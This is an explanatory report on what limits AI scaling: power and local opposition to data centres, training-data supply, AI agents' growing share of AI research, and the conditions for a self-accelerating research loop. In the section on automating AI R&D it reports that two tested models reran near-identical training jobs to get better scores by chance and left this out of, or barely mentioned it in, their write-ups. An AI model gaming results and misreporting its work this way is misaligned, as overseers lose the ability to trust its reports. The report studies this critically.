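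The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. If chips also do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, computing power could grow only about 1.75-fold a year, less than the two- to threefold growth that chip factories can probably sustain. On those numbers, electricity would be a tighter limit than chip production.

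But efficiency may be improving faster than that. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. On these figures, compute per unit of electricity doubled, and at that pace the IEA's forecast would allow 2.5-fold growth. Some of the chips sold in 2025 had not yet been switched on, so the true improvement was probably smaller. My best guess is that the two limits will be close together by the end of the decade.

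### Is power the lasting limit?

Jason Tofsky, who heads Goldman's investment banking for digital infrastructure, says "power is probably the forever bottleneck." The argument for this view is mostly that spending increases the supply of power more slowly than the supply of other inputs. TSMC could expand its chip packaging quickly, but a new transmission line has to cross many people's land and get approval from several authorities, and the median American power project takes about five years from application to operation. Power needs also accumulate, because chips installed last year still draw electricity this year, so every new batch needs additional supply unless it replaces old chips.

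Company leaders agree. Gillett quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. They know their own constraints well, but Huang's remark also suits Nvidia, which advertises how much work its chips do per megawatt.

However, electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so a developer can outbid almost any other user and pay for workarounds that an ordinary factory could not afford.

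The Abilene campus gives a rough test. At $40 billion for 1.2 GW, it costs about $33 billion per gigawatt. Gillett expects the real cost to be well over $40 billion, which would make electricity's share smaller. If the investment lasts five years, since chips age quickly, a one-gigawatt site costs $6.7 billion a year. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. The electricity prices below are illustrative, and large American customers typically pay between the first two.

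| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Share of annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | 6% |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | 12% |
| $200 | $1.75 billion | 21% |

The calculation leaves out interest, staff and maintenance, and including them would reduce electricity's share further. Electricity would have to cost about $760 per megawatt-hour to match the cost of the site.

Waiting for power costs far more than paying a high price for it. A finished one-gigawatt site with no power loses about $560 million of its value each month, or $6.7 billion over a year. Paying $200 per megawatt-hour for electricity instead of $100 adds $73 million a month, or $4.4 billion over the chips' five-year life. A developer would therefore do better to pay double for those five years than to wait a year for cheap power. Building an on-site gas plant would also cost less than a year's delay. Assuming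 $3 billion per gigawatt, a plant with the IEA's 30% to 70% of extra capacity would cost $3.9 to $5.1 billion. A developer could avoid some of the loss from delay by not buying chips until the power was certain, but would still give up a year of revenue.

The price of electricity will not stop anyone from building a frontier data centre, but a developer often cannot buy what it needs at any price. Offering more money does not move an applicant forward in a first-come, first-served queue. If one company pays extra for a turbine due next year, another company waits longer, and the total supply of turbines rises only when manufacturers build more factories. High prices encourage them to do so, but they have to believe that the demand will last.

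Electricity is more likely to delay AI's growth than to cap it. A wealthy company will usually get the power it needs, but later than it wanted and at a higher price. For the industry as a whole, extra power would add little until the memory shortage eases. After that, the grid projects and turbine orders that companies began in 2024 and 2025 will matter a great deal, because new ones will be too late to supply power in 2028.

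### Local consent

Local opposition is harder to resolve with money. Between January and October 2026, developers cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects, and Goldman links 76 of them directly to local opposition, which no improvement in turbines or transformers would have changed. The count gives small and large sites equal weight, and a developer who gives up in one county may build in the next.

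Many residents worry that a data centre will raise their electricity bills, and whether it does depends on the local grid. If supply is tight, the utility has to build plants and lines to serve the data centre, and everyone may share the cost. Bills can fall if the grid has spare capacity, because a data centre with steady demand helps pay for existing equipment. Residents fare worst when the utility builds for a data centre that then opens late or half empty.

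Regulators can protect other customers by charging data centres separately for the upgrades they cause, and Mills reports that technology companies are considering paying directly for plants and lines. They can afford to, since a surcharge of $10 per megawatt-hour on the one-gigawatt site above would raise about $88 million a year and add only about 1% to the site's annual costs.

Money is less useful against other objections. The IEA cites surveys in which people also worry about AI's effects on jobs, the environment and society, and a lower bill won't satisfy someone who thinks the data centre should not exist. Some governments respond with a moratorium, a temporary halt to new approvals. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, and in the meantime many developers went across the border to Johor in Malaysia. A moratorium in one small place mostly moves construction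 elsewhere. Simultaneous moratoriums in many American states would slow AI much more, because Goldman expects most of the growth to be in the United States. On-site gas plants would be little help then, because neighbours could object to those too.

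## Has the supply of training data run out?

Public text for training has probably not run out, despite a well-known 2022 forecast that the best of it would be gone by 2026. Developers are short of data in particular fields and of reliable ways to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why larger models need more text

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. It treats the loss as a sum of three terms:

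L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The second term is large when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is large when it has trained on too little text. Enlarging the model without adding text shrinks only the second term, so the gains fade as the model grows.

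Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and a given amount of compute produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The optimal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. By this rule, a pretraining run of 5e26 FLOP, as large as all of Grok 4's training, needs about 41 trillion tokens. The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 needs about 820 trillion. Many developers overtrain, using even more tokens per parameter than this rule gives, to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

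### Two forecasts of exhaustion

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

The same researchers moved the date to 2028 in the 2024 version of a second paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Will we run out of data?*, because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI's summary of the new version, also titled *Will we run out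 of data?*, gives a usable stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold.

The raw stock, before any adjustment for quality or repetition, is larger:

| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 |
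| All pages that search engines index | 510 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

The 2022 forecast was wrong, and although the 2024 forecast could still come true, disclosed dataset sizes have grown more slowly than it assumed. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, a similar project in late 2026 would use more than 100 trillion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 8% of the usable stock. Beam is not a frontier model. Companies that build frontier models may be much closer to the limit, but they rarely publish the size of their datasets.

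Pretraining runs stopped growing for a while partly for reasons unrelated to the supply of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies ran out of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Since early 2026, OpenAI's models have improved faster at predicting text than they did before, which would be surprising if training data were severely short.

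Running out of training data would not immediately stop progress. Epoch AI estimates that if the dataset stayed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models alone could deliver gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

### Repeating text and filtering less of it

An epoch is one pass through a dataset. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) recounts the 2023 result that became the usual guide to repeating training data. Training for up to about four epochs works almost as well as using the same amount of fresh text. Further repetition brings worthwhile gains until about 16 epochs, and the gains end at 40.

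Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss of value more directly by training small models on both repeated and fresh text. For example, if a model trained four times on 1 billion tokens is as good as one trained once on 3.1 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.1 billion fresh ones, or 0.7 of a fresh token each. In their experiments, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about five epochs for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300.

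When the amount of training data is fixed, adding compute eventually makes the model worse. Chai and Xiong predict that the best run on half a billion unique tokens trains a model with 164 million parameters for 5.3 epochs, or passes through the data, and that using more compute in any of the ways they studied would raise the loss. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples at the expense of learning general patterns.

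Better training methods can delay this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two methods together. The estimate assumes unlimited compute and comes from a dataset of 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of Beam's. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random parts of the input during training had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

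Developers also discard most of the web text they collect. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, simple rules removed 76% of the web pages before any finer selection. One widely used dataset keeps 1–2% of the Common Crawl text it started from.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether large models need this filtering. It compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Small models learned more from the filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample once they had trained for long enough. Adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped too, perhaps because the words on a page reveal something about its subject in any order.

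By one extrapolation, training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at around 1e30 FLOP. That is five times the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so filtering probably still makes sense for the rest of this decade. After that, developers with more compute could use more of the web.

### Text that models write

Models can also write training text, and do it best by rewriting what people have written. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no advantage, and training only on textbooks that models wrote from scratch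 did worse.

Using a more capable model to write synthetic training text does not help much. Kang and colleagues found that models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports that the benefit stops growing as the generating model becomes more capable. This suggests to me that rephrasing mostly helps a model extract what is already in the human text. Generating the synthetic text takes a tolerable share of computing time. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), it took 19% of the total for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

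The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a model learns the distribution of people's heights from a sample and generates a new sample, and the next model is trained only on that new sample. Each sample misses some of the rarest heights, and its average is slightly off. Over many rounds, the spread shrinks towards zero and the average drifts away from the true average.

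The risk of model collapse in practice depends on what the developer does with the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and point out that many of the alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after each training round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it avoids collapse. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero.

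These two results conflict less than they seem to. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has already used all the real text needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are closer to that situation. They found no degradation from rephrased text, but mixtures that included synthetic textbooks showed some of the predicted signs of collapse. However, they tested only one round of training, and the web will contain text from models trained over many rounds.

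Checking synthetic data before using it helps a great deal. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without checks, the digits degenerated. When a separate verifier rejected the bad ones, they became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the theory in the paper predicts that the gains will stall, and may reverse, unless the verifier is perfect, because in the long run the model converges on whatever the verifier treats as correct.

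### Video, private messages and paid experts

Images and video would add a lot of data, though nobody knows how much training on them improves a model's other abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they could add the equivalent of 400 trillion text tokens, enough for training runs ten times larger. The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens an image is worth. Epoch AI assumed 22, while one model of the time used 1,024. This is partly why data was the most uncertain of the four constraints on scaling that Epoch AI considered.

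Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps and closed social platforms each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Training on this data would seriously violate people's privacy, and several competing companies control it. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

Paying people to write is far too slow for general pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Specialist text is more promising because a model can learn a lot from a small amount. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a model learned more from 4 billion tokens of mathematics used carefully than from 73 billion used in the ordinary way. If 10,000 experts each wrote 1,000 words on 250 days a year, they would produce about 3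 billion tokens, which is around 0.01% of Beam's training text but close to the 4 billion tokens of mathematics in that experiment.

### Learning from tasks that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model trains in an environment, which consists of a task, the files and tools that go with it, and a program that scores the result. The model makes many attempts at the task, called rollouts, and the program scores each one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Because the model produces its own data this way, the developer needs good tasks and scoring programs more than it needs text.

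Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts for Beam in four weeks, using 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The tasks included programming, mathematics, web search and professional office work. Beam's results kept improving as the company used more compute for this stage of training, with no sign of a plateau. This is one company's account of one model, but it suggests that a developer with enough environments can keep improving a model by adding compute.

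AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, largely because checking an answer in these fields is much easier than finding one. A program can run code against a set of tests in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. If a model solves a problem in only 1% of attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts, and a perfect checker will pick out the success. The model can then learn from a solution it rarely finds. Games work the same way, since the rules determine who won. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, than to train the network.

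The method deteriorates quickly when the checker is imperfect. The figures in the table are based on an assumed checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

A checker that accepts one in 20 wrong answers may be adequate for easy tasks. On hard tasks, where nearly all attempts fail, most of the answers it accepts are wrong. The checker has to improve as tasks get harder, which is also when people find answers hardest to judge.

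### When grading is slow or disputed

Many important tasks have no quick test. A clinical trial can take years to show whether a treatment works, and good lawyers may disagree about the same contract. More text about medicine or law would help a model sound like an expert, but it would not show the model which of its new answers were right.

People can grade such work, but not as much of it as a program can. Spending ten minutes on each of Beam's 100 million rollouts would have taken human experts about 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 working years. Experts would probably make better use of their time by writing a detailed marking guide that a model can apply to thousands of attempts.

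That makes another model the judge. Epoch AI is fairly hopeful about this, since reviewing a research paper is easier than writing one and language models can already evaluate some work about as well as people can. The result from Yi and colleagues suggests caution, because a model trained against a judge will move towards the judge's judgments, including the wrong ones. In these fields, I think reliable grading is a scarcer input than text. The shortage would matter less if the skills that models learn in mathematics and programming carried over to other fields, but it is unclear how far they do.

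### Do better methods make the data last?

Another argument is that data will never be the main limit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn as much from a given dataset as it previously would have from a larger one.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If better methods multiply the value of each token by G, the best amount of text to train on grows with the square root of C/G, where C is training compute. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. If methods don't change, the need for text grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, and a developer that uses 24 trillion tokens now would want about 1,000 trillion in five years. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that methods improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If all of that improvement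 made data go further, the need for text would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year, reaching about 100 trillion tokens in five years, well within the usable stock.

Those gains may be less reliable than the calculation assumes, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many of them depend on growing compute. Any gains that came from better data cannot be counted on to make up for a shortage of data.

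*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, calling data "the true limiting factor" because the web grows slowly while compute grows exponentially. The paper treats compute as effectively unbounded, which is hard to accept while memory makers are sold out. Its argument is stronger for the fields where it says data is already scarce, including medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English. A method that doubles the value of every token does little for a field with almost no good examples, and it can't teach a model whether a treatment worked if nobody recorded the outcome.

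## Are human researchers still a scarce input?

AI agents now do much of the engineering in AI research, so a lab can run many more experiments with the same staff. People who can choose good questions and spot wrong answers are still scarce, because models are much less reliable at those tasks.

A typical project starts with a question, such as whether a new training method would help a model with long tasks. A researcher thinks of possible answers, decides which ones are worth the computing time, writes the code, fixes the runs that crash and works out what the results mean. Epoch AI divides this work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it.

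### What agents already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how the company's researchers use its agents. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

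Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves finished models. The difference is plausible because a failing run often shows familiar signs, while serving code has to be both fast and correct on many chips.

People also step in more often than the headline figures suggest. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a small part of the agents' work.

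*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an index Anthropic uses to estimate how much of its research its model Claude performs. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous. Claude's ratings of its own contribution are weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

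METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

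### Why a few people still cost so much

Researchers already use agents on a scale that rivals the cost of their own time. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage has recently grown at about that rate. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that many teams value their agents more than an additional colleague.

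Companies have offered some AI researchers very large sums. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The same month, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory.

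These offers make more sense if the companies are paying for research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats taste in experiments as a multiplier on experimental compute. A researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments as a colleague to reach the same result has twice the taste, and hiring that person is like doubling the speed of the laboratory's chips. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 goes to research, someone who makes research compute 1% more productive is worth $250 million a year to the company.

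Experienced researchers can cost far less than that. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and valued their time at $119 an hour, or about $240,000 a year for full-time work. The enormous offers are therefore evidence that a few proven people are scarce, not that everyone who can do machine learning is. Some of the money probably buys knowledge of a rival's methods.

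Most of those proven people work for, or have recently left, a handful of companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts only five companies as frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The list leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that those five had about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It is hard to learn how a very large training run fails without access to one, so a new competitor has to recruit from the companies that already have the chips.

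Immigration rules restrict the pool further, though not equally for every employer. American companies hire many foreign researchers on the H-1B visa, which is capped at 85,000 a year for most private employers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. In early 2026 the government began weighting the visa lottery by pay, so that a worker at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a worker at the lowest gets one.

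Frontier companies can afford both changes. The fee equals the cost of about 42 days of agent use by the median OpenAI researcher, and the companies' recruits will often qualify for the higher wage levels. Universities and start-ups, which train many of the people frontier companies later hire, have less money for the fee. If the rules reduce the supply of researchers, the effect may therefore take several years to reach the largest laboratories.

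### Can a model invent a method?

The value of those few people depends on how soon models can do their work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are also getting harder to measure. Several groups tried to measure them in 2026 with tests that let the model choose how to reach a result.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could make a discovery that people had recently made. They gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut off internet access, and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

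On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models reran almost identical training jobs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. A laboratory using these agents would need someone to check every result, which would offset some of the time the agents save.

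GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after the SDPO paper and had probably trained on it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. In this case, a good idea would not have been enough to reproduce SDPO's performance, though the evidence covers only one method and a handful of models.

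### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, neither of which came with a score to improve. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

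The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering went well. The agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help on those steps. Nearly all the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped the promising ones after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not design a better study.

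Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When one question was rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred. Models have improved since then. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental design, the newer Opus 5.5 was almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8.

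### Choosing between proposals and designing experiments

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the judgement of research plans on its own. Models saw 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, newer models still scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

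Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE compares models with expert opinion, not with how the research turned out. Experts can agree on a bad proposal, so a company that wants to delegate the choice of projects would need better evidence that the model chooses well.

TasteVal gives a much more favourable picture. To test experimental design separately from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model describe each experiment to a fixed coding agent, which ran it and reported back. The human experts used the same agent. The eight tasks included choosing training data and improving small models, and each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The best expert attempt on each task set the standard.

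The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the best models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result efficiently, but more slowly at reaching a better one. The tasks also favour the models because each has a clear score, which usually arrives within ten minutes.

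Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much the score mattered by hiding it on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the model was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, the drop may explain why models do so well here and so badly on TASTE. Seeing a result after every experiment lets a model correct poor choices, which it can't do when it ranks proposals before anyone has done the work.

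### Is it harder to have ideas or to check them?

The researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than having ideas, and they were right about the engineering. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 15 of them made a similar distinction between ideas and execution, often expecting ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because a model can easily produce many ideas but has to pick out the good ones.

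The case that ideas are still scarce rests on the rare discoveries that change a field. One doctoral student in the study argued that current language models could not produce such discoveries, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will matter. The student also said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. This argument concerns validating ideas as much as producing them.

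Jaffe and Sherburn's results add little to the case for ideas, because their test doesn't show much about whether experts or models have better ones. They used a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component, but they found none among the experts' submissions either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

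The other evidence suggests that validation is the more immediate problem. Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with sensible hypotheses but misjudged what their experiments had shown. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake chance variation for progress and base its next experiment on it.

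AI reviewers could help, since they found many of the faults that human graders later found in the two rejected papers. But the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognized bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Models can also save compute by predicting an experiment's result before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments, using as a baseline the naive guess that the next score would equal the last one. The best models had closed about half the gap between that baseline and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030, much slower progress than their gains in compute efficiency.

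People may lose their advantage in ideas sooner than they expect. OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers credited humans with those in the sample. But they said the company's agent, Codex, had helped produce important pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

### Where better models would help most

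Capability still limits open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. More money would have added little. A model with better judgement, or a person who told the agent to go back and test its first idea properly, would have changed the result more. Capability is probably also the limit in choosing between research proposals, and OpenAI's agents need to get better at writing serving code before more copies of them would help much with that work.

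Monitoring training runs is different, because agents already do most of it successfully. Capability is also becoming less of a limit on designing experiments that have a clear, quick score. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. If the effect is real, a laboratory can get more experimental skill by using more inference compute instead of waiting for a better model or hiring another expert.

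How much human judgement matters to the pace of AI depends on how much of the progress comes from problems with a clear score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect such problems to bring rapid gains in efficiency but not an explosion in AI progress overall. They acknowledge that they are known for this position. Nobody has measured what share of progress comes from these problems. If the share is large, agents could produce far more worthwhile experiments than researchers do now, and a laboratory would run short of chips for them before it ran short of people.

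## Would a shortage of compute stop AI from accelerating its own research?

A shortage of compute has not yet stopped AI from speeding up AI research, but it may keep that speed-up from compounding. Much depends on whether researchers can keep finding good methods with experiments that use little compute, and the published data are too weak to settle the question.

Better models help researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when a company adds no chips or people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Automating all of AI research would not guarantee one because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the loop can weaken if each idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine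 able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion.

### How strong the loop has to be

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let ΔA be the amount that researchers add to it in a year. Progress accelerates if the growth rate, ΔA/A, rises as A rises. So when A goes up by 1%, ΔA has to go up by more than 1%.

Existing algorithms affect ΔA in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make models more capable, so that the models give researchers more help. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and add up the results. Progress then accelerates without extra inputs if

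a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect on ΔA of 1% more efficiency, b is the gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, and c is the rise in ΔA from 1% more capability, all in per cent. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, then a + bc is 0.8 and growth slows. If c rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, so steady growth has required more and more researchers.

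To estimate the sum for AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. They treat people, experiments and AI labour as a single quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
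- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.
- The response of research effort to capability is unknown, but it has to be more than 1/6.5, or 0.15.

A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed a gain of that size from one small upgrade.

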